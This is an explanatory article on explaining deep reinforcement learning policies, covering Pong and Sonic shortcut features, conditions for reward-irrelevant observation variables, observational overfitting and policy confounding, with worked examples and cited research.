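# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies when most observation variables do not affect reward

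## What is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and what would explain it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, a power grid) and receives a number called the reward after each action. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. What the network has learned is stored in a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why it chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to find these reasons.

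Throughout the field, agents often receive far more information than their tasks require, and most of what a camera or a bank of sensors delivers does not affect reward. Anyone explaining an agent's behaviour has to identify which of this information the network uses.

### The vocabulary, in a game of Pong

The Atari table-tennis game Pong is simple enough to illustrate every term. In the widely used research version documented in Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the agent controls the right paddle and a built-in program controls the left. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so an observation contains 100,800 numbers. The agent then chooses an action from six joystick and button codes, though only moving up and moving down affect play. It gains a point of reward when the ball gets past the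 opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. The reward is zero on most steps.

The underlying state is the set of facts that determine what happens next, here the ball's position and velocity and the positions of the two paddles. A single image shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so it reveals only part of the state. Designers often get round this by feeding the network several recent frames at once. Other observations can reveal much less. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, where the same view of a door could belong to many different places. Many papers use "state" for whatever the network receives, which is harmless only when the observation shows the whole state.

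The observation is also a design choice. Pong comes in a version where the agent receives the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of the picture, which gives some idea of how much unneeded information the picture can contain.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of present and future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

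Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, which would be useless in Pong because the paddle has to start moving well before the point is decided.

A policy, written π, is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the ball is coming in high, and the agent moves up with probability 0.8, moves down with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.1. If Q is 0.5 for moving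 up, −0.7 for moving down and −0.3 for staying put, then V is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, 0.3. An action's advantage is Q − V, which is 0.2 for moving up and −1.0 for moving down.

### Actor and critic

A neural network can produce a policy in two main ways. A deep Q-network outputs an estimate of Q for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the policy is implicit in the value estimates. In an actor-critic method, the network (or pair of networks) outputs both the actor, which is the policy itself, and the critic, which estimates V. The critic does not choose actions. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the return after it is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if the return is lower.

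Actor and critic often share most of their layers. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a single network with one output for the action probabilities, one for the value, and all other layers shared. This matters for explanation because the actor and critic need different information. In Pong, for example, the score at the top of the screen hardly affects where the paddle should go, but it helps the critic predict how much reward is still to come, because a game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

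*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared layers with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. The agents were trained on Procgen, a suite of games with many generated levels. With separate layers, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features did, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's features also carried more information about which action the agent had taken, and the critic's carried less. So some of the information in a shared layer may be there because the critic uses it, and anyone explaining such a network has to say whether they are explaining the actor's output or the critic's.

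### Why did the paddle move up?

A Pong screen shows a ball, two paddles, a score and a background. The agent's paddle moves up, and someone asks why.

Most people who know the game would accept that the agent moved its paddle up because the ball was heading for a spot above it. The computer opponent also follows the ball, so in ordinary play the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent that only copied the opponent's paddle would often move up at the same moments as one that followed the ball, and would win many of the same points.

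Something like this happened in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained standard deep agents that scored well at Pong, and importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that weigh most in a decision, suggested sensible reasons for the agents' moves. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it active, the agents failed even to catch the ball. Part of the failure could be because the agents had never seen a Pong screen without an opponent in training, but an agent that relied only on the ball should have had little trouble.

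They describe the shortcut as previously unknown, though an earlier paper had suspected it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents whose opponent moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. The first group learned much better policies, and the paper inferred that they used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. Hiding the paddle tests this more directly than comparing scores.

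The items on the screen therefore relate to reward in different ways. The background colour has no effect on reward, so it is an irrelevant variable, though the exact conditions for irrelevance take some care to state. The opponent's paddle is relevant because its position determines whether the ball comes back. As a guide to where the ball is, however, the paddle is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with success during training but does not cause it. Relevance also varies between games. Delfosse and colleagues note that colours are useless in Pong but necessary in Ms. Pac-Man, where they distinguish vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

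The person asking about the paddle wants to know which variables the policy responds to. This is a fact about the network, but it is easy to confuse with a fact about the game, namely which variables affect reward. People who understand Pong expect these to be the same variables, so they will tend to accept an answer about the game as an answer about the network.

### One move or the whole policy

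A local explanation accounts for a single decision, for example that the paddle went up in this frame because of the ball's position. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the agent tracks the opponent's paddle in most situations. A local explanation can be correct for its frame and still give a poor idea of what the agent will do in the next game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) adds an intermediate kind of explanation, which accounts for a particular sequence of moves.

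Sequences of decisions matter more when explaining a reinforcement learning policy than when explaining an image classifier, whose decisions can be explained one at a time. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, note that an explanation of an agent will often have to cover several related actions, as in "I did A, B and C to avoid a penalty for Z". They add that agents usually learn without human-labelled examples linking what they observe to what they should do, which leaves less material for building readable explanations.

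Explanations can be added after training or built into the policy. With post-hoc methods, researchers try to interpret a finished network. Intrinsic explainability means building the policy in a readable form from the start. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, gives decision trees and short programs as typical forms. Delfosse and colleagues propose agents of this kind as a remedy for the Pong shortcut. Their agents convert the screen into named objects and relations, such as the distance between ball and paddle, and a decision tree then uses these to pick the action. A person can therefore remove the opponent's position from the tree's inputs.

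The same researchers acknowledge that such a tree becomes hard to inspect when it is given many irrelevant concepts. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also warn that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. Their example is attention, a network component that weights parts of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

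### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations for language-processing systems, and the distinction applies equally to Pong. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output, which for an agent means how well it matches what the policy computes. "The ball was heading up there" is a plausible explanation for any competent Pong player's move, but it is faithful only if the player uses information about the ball to choose that move.

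Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

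*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2017) examines a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought the agent had learned to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. Saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how much each part of the image contributes, were evidence against this explanation. As the ball approached, the agent seemed to respond to little besides its own paddle, and hardly to the ball. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the deterministic nature of the game. This explanation has more evidence than the first, but the evidence is a heatmap, which may not be faithful to how the agent chooses its actions.

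*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. "Follow the ball" and "follow the opponent's paddle" produce much the same moves in ordinary play, so watching ordinary play will not tell them apart. Someone has to intervene by changing one thing on the screen while holding the rest fixed. Wells and Bednarz trace this idea to Johnson's 1994 system for a simulated fighter pilot, which went back to the moment of a decision and repeatedly altered the situation to find out which changes would have led to a different action.

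An explanation probably can't be completely faithful, because it simplifies and so will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, "it follows the ball" may work well as a prediction of an agent that copies its opponent's paddle, but only until the opponent stops tracking the ball. Measuring how faithful an explanation is remains an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because researchers have only indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For reinforcement learning, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) report in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the common test is to remove the features an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops, then remove the other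 features and check that it holds up.

### The families of technique

The literature has grown quickly. Wells and Bednarz found 25 studies to review in 2021, 16 of them on video games, and Saulières covers more than 250 papers, though with broader selection rules. No standard classification of methods has emerged. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by whether they point to input features, to the training process and the components of the task, or to long-term behaviour. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Qing, Liu and colleagues object that some methods fit more than one of these categories, and sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Cheng and colleagues use four levels (features, time steps, training data and the model itself). Qing, Liu and colleagues also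 find no agreed definition of explainable reinforcement learning.

For a reader asking about the paddle, it is more useful to group methods by what they produce.

| Family | What it produces |
| --- | --- |
| Attribution | A number for each pixel or variable, stating how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. |
| Learned masks | A set of weights, found by training, that hides parts of the observation or whole time steps while disturbing the agent's behaviour or reward as little as possible. |
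| Explanation through reward | An account of an action in terms of the rewards that the agent's value estimates predict from it. |
| Surrogates | A simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the finished network. |
| Internal features | A description of what the network's hidden layers encode, such as the height of the ball. |
| Readable architectures | A policy that takes the form of rules, a tree, a program or a chain of named concepts from the outset. |

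There is already substantial work on explaining whole policies. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a simpler surrogate to an opaque one, half of those 34 using decision trees. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that a surrogate can fail to represent the original agent. The surveys include less work on internal features, and that work is newer. Cheng and colleagues cite a single example, which uses sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features) on a language model. None of these surveys classifies methods by how they handle irrelevant input.

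## Which observation variables can a policy ignore without losing reward?

Whether a variable is irrelevant depends on the environment, so in principle one can establish it before training any network. A variable that does not appear in the reward formula can still affect later reward by changing what happens next, so checking the formula is not enough.

### Two conditions

Split the observation into two parts, x and z, and assume for now that together they show the whole underlying state. A policy can ignore z without losing reward if, for every x, z and action a,

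R(x, z, a) = R(x, a)

P(x′ | x, z, a) = P(x′ | x, a)

Here R is the expected reward for taking action a, P is a probability, and x′ is the value of x at the next time step. The reward condition means that z does not affect the current reward. The transition condition means that z does not affect the next x, and so does not affect later rewards. If both hold, the variables in z are reward-independent. The conditions do not restrict how z itself changes.

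Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives an early version of this definition for subtasks. That version requires z to change independently of x. The version in *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) lets the next z depend on x as well.

To see why the conditions are sufficient, consider value iteration, a procedure that computes the optimal action-values Q\* by starting from zero and repeatedly applying

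Q_{k+1}(x, z, a) = R(x, z, a) + γ Σ_{x′, z′} P(x′, z′ | x, z, a) max_{a′} Q_k(x′, z′, a′)

Q_0 is zero everywhere, so it does not depend on z. Now suppose that Q_k does not depend on z either. The best value available at the next step then depends only on x′. For each x′, the probabilities of the different z′ add up to P(x′ | x, z, a), which equals P(x′ | x, a) by the transition condition. Replacing the reward with R(x, a) gives

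Q_{k+1}(x, z, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) max_{a′} Q_k(x′, a′)

and z has dropped out of the right-hand side. By induction, no Q_k depends on z. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the Q_k converge to Q\*, so Q\* does not depend on z either. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q\* needs only x.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot can move left or right along a corridor of five cells. If it stops in cell 3, its next action earns a reward of 10, whatever that action is, and the episode ends. All other rewards are zero, so the reward depends only on position. On a dry floor, each move takes the robot one cell. On a wet floor, it slides two cells unless a wall stops it sooner. The floor stays wet or dry for the whole episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

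If the robot is in cell 2 and the floor is dry, moving right gets it to cell 3 in one move, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving left first takes three moves, which is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If the floor is wet, moving right carries the robot past the goal to cell 4, and it then has to slide into the far wall and come back. That also takes three moves in total and is worth 7.29. Moving left takes it to the near wall, and from there it slides into cell 3, which takes two moves and is worth 8.1. So the robot should go right when the floor is dry and left when it is wet. Wetness affects the best move even though it doesn't appear in the reward formula, because it fails the transition condition.

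*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) states that an agent needs the reward's indirect causes as well as its direct ones, because it maximises return over many steps. One can find these causes by starting at the reward and collecting every variable that influences it, then every variable that influences those, until there are no new variables to add.

The following five examples show which variables a policy can ignore without losing reward and which it can't. The last is a weather signal that sets the size of a bonus the robot receives regardless of its actions.

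| Variable | Affects reward directly? | Affects the next position? | Can the policy ignore it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Yes | Yes | No |
| Battery level | No | Only when empty | Only while there is plenty of charge |
| Floor wetness | No | Yes | No |
| Lamp colour | No | No | Yes |
| Bonus signal | Yes | No | Yes, although it changes the values |

A policy can ignore a variable that its actions change if that variable doesn't affect reward, either directly or through other variables. The lamp would be irrelevant even if a motion sensor changed its colour every time the robot moved. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) added 40 distractors to simulated robots' observations. They computed 20 from the robot's action and drew the other 20 at random, and none affected the reward or the robot's movement.

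An agent may need a variable that it cannot control. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) describes an environment that rewards the agent only when its action matches a bit, which by default has an even chance of flipping at each step. The agent cannot influence or predict the bit, but it must observe the bit to choose the right action. A training method that kept only controllable or predictable features would discard the only feature the agent needs.

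The battery is a harder case. Charge is relevant because an empty battery stops the robot, but a robot with charge for 90 moves should act just like one with charge for 91. *CAMPs* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) notes that most variables can affect reward under some sequence of actions, so a strict definition of relevance rarely rules out many. It therefore defines relevance within a context, which restricts the states and actions under consideration. For example, the weather is irrelevant to a household robot as long as it stays indoors. Likewise, the battery could be irrelevant in every situation where anyone has tested the corridor robot but relevant in others.

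### Irrelevant given what else?

If the robot has two identical position sensors, its policy can ignore either one without losing reward, but not both. Jong and Stone (2005) make this point about duplicated variables in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. Testing each variable separately and then dropping all that pass can therefore lose reward. Whether a set of variables is irrelevant depends on which variables remain.

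The proof also assumed that the observation shows the whole state. Suppose the position sensor breaks, and the lamps are red at one end of the corridor and green at the other. Lamp colour then helps the robot work out where it is, even though the colour does not affect its position. An agent's behaviour can also make an irrelevant variable informative, an effect called policy confounding.

With images, the split between relevant and irrelevant has to apply to the variables that determine the pixels. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, report that between 92.6% and 99.7% of the pixels were irrelevant in their 14 image-based control tasks. But a pixel that shows background in one frame may show the robot's leg in the next, so there may be few or no pixels that a policy can always ignore. Luo and colleagues instead assume that a relevant state and irrelevant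 noise together generate each image, and that the image contains enough information to recover the relevant state.

### What the definition leaves open

The proof shows that some optimal policy ignores z, but not that all of them do. In cell 3, the corridor robot earns 10 whichever way it moves, so it could go left under a green lamp and right under a red one without losing reward. Luo and colleagues give a general counterexample with two equally good actions. Dietterich's paper avoids this problem by breaking ties with a fixed order of preference among actions. Without such a rule, an optimal policy can respond to an irrelevant variable, so when an explanation highlights the lamp, the explanation may be accurate and the policy may still be optimal.

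The induction concerned Q\*, the action-values under optimal play, but a critic usually estimates the action-values of the agent's current policy. If that policy goes right from cell 2 under a green lamp and left under a red one, and the lamp keeps its colour, then the expected return from cell 2 depends on the lamp. A critic whose estimates change with lamp colour may therefore be correct. Luo and colleagues prove that action-values can depend on the noise in this way whenever a policy's actions depend on it.

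Some variables also affect the action-values but not the choice of action. In cell 1, the robot should go right whether the floor is wet or dry, although going right is worth 9 on a wet floor and 8.1 on a dry one. Jong and Stone call a variable "policy irrelevant" in a state if some action is optimal there whatever the variable's value. They looked for such variables in a simulated taxi game by training an agent 25 times and running statistical tests on the action-values it learned. The tests indicated that the passenger's destination was policy irrelevant while the passenger was waiting for the taxi, and relevant once the passenger was inside.

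Variables that are irrelevant in this weaker sense can safely be ignored when describing a finished policy, but not when training one. Jong and Stone give a small example in which one action earns more immediately but leads to the worse of two later states. The variable that distinguishes those two states is policy irrelevant everywhere. If it is removed before training, the learner cannot tell the later states apart and wrongly settles on the action with the larger immediate reward.

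### A bonus the robot cannot influence

The bonus signal fails the reward condition because it changes how much reward the robot receives. But it adds the same amount to the value of every action. If going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 3, a bonus of 5 makes them worth 7 and 8, so going right is still the best action.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this. They split the state into a part e, which actions can affect, and an exogenous part u, which they cannot:

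P(e′, u′ | e, u, a) = P(u′ | u) P(e′ | e, u, a)

They also assume that the reward is a sum of two terms, R_exo(u) + R_end(e, u, a). For an agent with h steps left, the optimal value then splits as well:

V(e, u; h) = V_exo(u; h) + V_end(e, u; h)

V_exo(u; h) = R_exo(u) + γ E[V_exo(u′; h−1)]

V_end(e, u; h) = max_a { R_end(e, u, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, u′; h−1)] }

E is the expected value over what happens next, and the R terms are average rewards. The proof is again by induction. With one step left, R_exo(u) is the same for every action, so it can be moved outside the maximum. With more steps left, the future exogenous value can be moved outside too, because no action affects u′. The equation for V_exo therefore contains no choice of action. This implies the paper's lemma that any optimal policy for the smaller problem, which has only the R_end rewards, is also optimal for the full problem.

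The smaller problem still has u in its state. If the weather that sets the bonus also wets the floor, the robot has to keep observing it. The robot can drop the weather signal only if the signal meets the two conditions for reward-independence once the bonus is removed. The bonus must also be independent of what the robot does. A bonus given at every step until the robot reaches cell 3 would not qualify, because a slow robot would collect more of it. The theorem rules this out by fixing the number of steps.

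The weather, like the score in Pong, can therefore be useful to the critic even when it is no use to the actor. The bonus can also slow training. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network, where performance depends heavily on the number and location of customers, so an algorithm needs many trials to detect the effect of its own actions. Removing the exogenous reward lowers their bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy, unless the two parts of the return are so negatively correlated that they partly cancel out.

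*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) uses "exogenous" only for factors that the agent cannot affect and that do not influence reward. An agent can safely ignore all of these factors, but not everything that is exogenous in the 2018 paper's sense.

### Finding the variables with a simulator

Applying these definitions requires knowing how the environment works. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, tried to find the relevant variables by experiment, for a robot that plans its actions with a simulator. They assume it is known which variables are exogenous. The task is to choose a mask, which here means a subset of those variables to keep. A good mask has a high return in the full environment after subtracting a penalty λ for each variable kept.

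They prove that a mask loses nothing if the omitted variables do not affect the reward, do not affect the part of the state that the robot controls, and change independently of the exogenous variables in the mask. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, since an omitted variable could depend on a kept one without doing any harm. Their algorithm approximates these conditions as follows:

1. For each exogenous variable, fix everything else at random, try several values of the variable, and record how much the reward varies. Repeat this for many random settings, and keep the variable if the average variance exceeds a threshold.
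2. For each variable not yet in the mask, measure the mutual information between its changes and those of the reduced state, which is a measure of how far they depend on each other. Add the variable with the highest score.
3. Plan using only the reduced state, run the resulting policy in the full simulator, and estimate the return minus the penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops improving or all the remaining scores are negligible.

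Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez tested this in two simulated domains that were too large to solve exactly. In a factory with 22 exogenous variables, the average return was 186 with the variables from step 1 alone and 226 with the full algorithm. In a crowd of other moving agents, with 124 exogenous variables, the returns were 260 and 545. Indirect influences therefore accounted for more than half of the final return in the crowd. For example, when other agents could move the object the robot was heading for, the algorithm learned to track an agent holding it.

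In the corridor, the method should keep wetness and leave out a lamp that changes at random. It would also keep the bonus signal, because the signal affects the reward and the algorithm never removes a variable after adding it. It could not drop a lamp that the robot's movements switch, because it considers only exogenous variables. Mutual information does not measure the direction of influence, so a lamp that turned blue on wet floors would get a positive score despite affecting nothing.

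The method makes some demanding assumptions. The simulator has to return a reward and a next state for any state and action. The reward has to be a sum of separate contributions from the exogenous variables, although one can merge variables that act jointly into a single variable. The researchers acknowledge that real agents in a crowd would react to the robot, so they would not be quite exogenous. They also report that mutual information takes a lot of computation for variables with many possible values, and that adding one variable at a time can miss variables that are informative only in combination.

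## Why does a trained policy respond to variables that do not affect its reward?

When an environment has irrelevant variables, some optimal policy ignores them, but training may not find that policy. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return. If a policy can get the same return by using the clock in the corner of a game's screen as by using the positions of the obstacles, nothing in the algorithm favours using the obstacles. The policy's reliance on the clock can then go unnoticed until something that stayed the same throughout training changes.

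### The scoreboard in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forward, and tested on 11 others. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner, although neither affects the reward. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats much the same run reaches the same places at the same times. The scoreboard and timer therefore indicate how far Sonic has got and which obstacle comes next.

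An agent trained to see only the scoreboard still reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. This shows that an agent can play the training levels from the scoreboard alone, but not that an ordinary agent does. Better evidence comes from covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. This raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small image-processing network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one called IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The improvement suggests that agents trained with the scoreboard visible had been relying on it.

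The test rewards were still far below 5,000, so the scoreboard seems to account for only a small part of the agents' poor performance on new levels. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which correlate with progress because they move backwards as Sonic moves forwards.

### Features that change from level to level

Song and colleagues call this problem observational overfitting. They model it by fixing the game's rules and varying only what the agent sees. On level θ, an underlying state s produces the observation

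φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f(s) stands for features that work the same way on every level, such as the positions of Sonic and the monsters, and g_θ(s) stands for features that depend on the level, such as background textures. The function h combines the two into one observation.

An agent that has f(s) does not need g_θ(s), but g_θ(s) is computed from the state, so within a single level it can be as informative as f(s). The corridor robot with two identical position sensors could likewise use either one. Here, however, the same value of g_θ(s) means something different on the next level. The loss in return from relying on g_θ(s) is the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return over all the levels that could occur.

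### A linear example

One can calculate what training does in a simple control problem called the linear quadratic regulator. The state s and the action a are lists of numbers, the next state is a linear function of both, and the agent tries to minimise a quadratic cost, which is a negative reward. If the agent saw s directly, the best action would be a = P s for some fixed matrix P. Instead, it receives

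o = [W_c s ; W_θ s]

The matrix W_c is the same on every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each level. Both have perpendicular columns of length 1, so W_cᵀ W_c = I and W_θᵀ W_θ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Each half of the observation is therefore a scrambled copy of the whole state, and multiplying it by the transpose of its matrix recovers the state.

The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation. Take any number α and let

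K_α = [α P W_cᵀ , (1 − α) P W_θᵀ]

On the training level this gives

K_α o = α P W_cᵀ W_c s + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ W_θ s = α P s + (1 − α) P s = P s

so the policy takes the best action whatever α is. With α = 1 it ignores the irrelevant half of the observation, with α = 0 it uses nothing else, and both earn the same return. On a new level θ′, the action is

K_α o′ = α P s + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ W_θ′ s

The product W_θᵀ W_θ′ combines two unrelated random matrices and is close to zero when there are many irrelevant dimensions. A policy with α = 0.5 therefore responds about half as strongly as it should, with some random error, and only a policy with α = 1 responds correctly on every level.

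### Why gradient descent keeps the irrelevant part

Gradient descent trains the policy by repeatedly changing the weights in the direction that reduces the cost fastest. Song and colleagues work out the result for a version with a single step and a cost of ½‖s + a‖², where the best action is −s. If W is W_c stacked on top of W_θ, the gradient is

(I + K W) Wᵀ

The factor in brackets is the policy's remaining error. It multiplies W_cᵀ to update the relevant weights and W_θᵀ to update the irrelevant ones, so the two sets of weights change by equal amounts. If both start at zero, they grow together until their combined output is correct, which happens at α = 0.5.

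Training on more levels helps, because every level pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, while the irrelevant features differ each time. After m levels, the relevant features supply m/(m + 1) of the correct action and the irrelevant ones supply the rest. With ten levels, one eleventh of the action still comes from features that will mean nothing on the next level. (This calculation assumes that the levels' random matrices are perpendicular to one another.)

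Real networks also respond to these variables because some of their random initial weights remain after training. Within a single training level, an observation built from n state variables can vary in only n directions, however many numbers it contains. Gradient descent never changes the initial weights in the remaining directions. These weights have no effect on the policy's output in the training level, but they add random error in a new one.

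The leftover initial weights can add much more to the cost than the split between relevant and irrelevant features does. Song and colleagues plot their formula around default values of 10 state variables, 1,000 irrelevant dimensions, 10 levels and initial weights with a variance of 1. At those values, the split adds about 0.05 to the expected cost on a new level, and the leftover weights add about 50. Taking no action would give a cost of 5. Initial weights are usually much smaller in practice, and the cost they add shrinks in proportion to their variance.

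In the one-step problem, adding irrelevant dimensions hardly changes the expected cost. But when Song and colleagues trained policies on the full problem with many steps, the generalisation gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so four times as many would about double it. Their default was 100 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant dimensions. They suspect that the many-step problem, which is not convex, leads gradient descent to worse solutions, but they did not prove this.

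### Extra layers

Song and colleagues also replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices, which amounts to adding layers. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the policy could not represent anything new. Even so, the gap shrank and the final weights were smaller. Widening the layers had a similar effect. This is called implicit regularisation, where the network's design affects which of many equally good solutions training finds.

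The results for nonlinear networks were less uniform. The researchers trained policies on standard simulated control tasks, with 30 relevant dimensions, 100 irrelevant ones and 10 training levels. Training clearly improved performance on new levels in some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not in others. Adding depth and width often helped, depending on the type of network.

In another test, image-processing networks received only the irrelevant half of the observation, so they could do well only by memorising each level. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The larger version was worse at exploiting irrelevant detail, although one might expect a larger network to be better at it.

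### Variables that predict nothing

Policies can also have trouble with variables that contain no information. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) added random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. Their humanoid robot normally has 376 observation variables. When they added enough noise to make up 90% of the input, for a total of 3,760 variables, two widely used actor-critic algorithms, SAC and TD3, failed to learn a decent policy within a million steps.

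In a standard network, every input connects to every unit in the first layer, so each noise variable affects the output until training reduces its weights. Grooten and colleagues started with only 20% of these connections. After every 1,000 steps, they removed the weakest 5% and added the same number at random. The connections became concentrated on the useful variables, and the method controlled the humanoid about as well with 90% noise as the standard algorithms did with none. For three simpler robots, this remained true up to 98% noise.

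The experiments measured return, so they do not directly show how strongly the standard policies responded to noise. But the new method changed only the connections from the inputs, which suggests those connections were a large part of the problem.

### Habits that change what a policy needs

The timer in Sonic predicts progress only because the agent keeps playing the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. A policy influences which situations the agent meets, and this can create correlations between variables that would be unrelated if the agent behaved differently.

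The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the first cell and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. After the first cell it sees only its location, though it can remember earlier observations.

At first the agent needs to remember the signal until it chooses a goal. Suppose it then comes to always take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From the second step on, its location reveals which signal it saw. It can forget the signal and still choose the right goal every time, as long as it never leaves its usual route.

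To define this formally, let Φ(s) be the variables that the policy uses in state s. Policy π confounds this choice of variables if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if a similar inequality holds for the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches the situation through its own habits. On the right, "do" means that someone sets those variables by intervention, so the remaining variables can take any possible values. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by habit always gets 1. An agent that someone has placed there gets 1 or −1, depending on a signal that its location no longer reveals.

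Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, an actor-critic method that learns only from recent experience. They tested the agents in the ordinary maze and in one with a patch of ice that pushed them from one route to the other. The agents improved on the icy maze at first, then got worse once they had settled on their routes, although they still did well in the ordinary maze.

The researchers also checked that the agents had stopped using the signal. They switched only its colour in the agents' stored observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a large effect near the end of the upper route. After 100,000 steps, it had an effect only in the first cell. The agents had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and then lost the ability.

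Suau and colleagues describe a maze, inspired by the Sonic result, in which an agent's habit lets it choose its moves using an irrelevant variable. The agent always starts in the same cell and must avoid penalty cells on the way to the goal. It can observe its location and the number of steps taken. The best move from a given cell does not depend on the step count. But once the agent always takes the same route, each step count corresponds to one location, so it can choose every move from the count alone. An accurate explanation of that policy would cite the step count and not the agent's location.

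### Breaking the habit

If narrow experience causes the problem, more varied experience should reduce it. Suau and colleagues tested this with deep Q-networks, which learn from stored experiences generated by many earlier policies. Agents with 100,000 stored experiences did well in both the original and altered versions of three mazes, while those with only 10,000 did worse in the altered versions.

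Random actions helped in some cases. In the icy maze, deep Q-networks with the small store recovered if they continued to take a random action 10% of the time. PPO agents also maintained their performance when random actions replaced 20% of their own. The same measures did not help in Key2Door, a task in which an agent must fetch a key and take it to a door at the end of a corridor.

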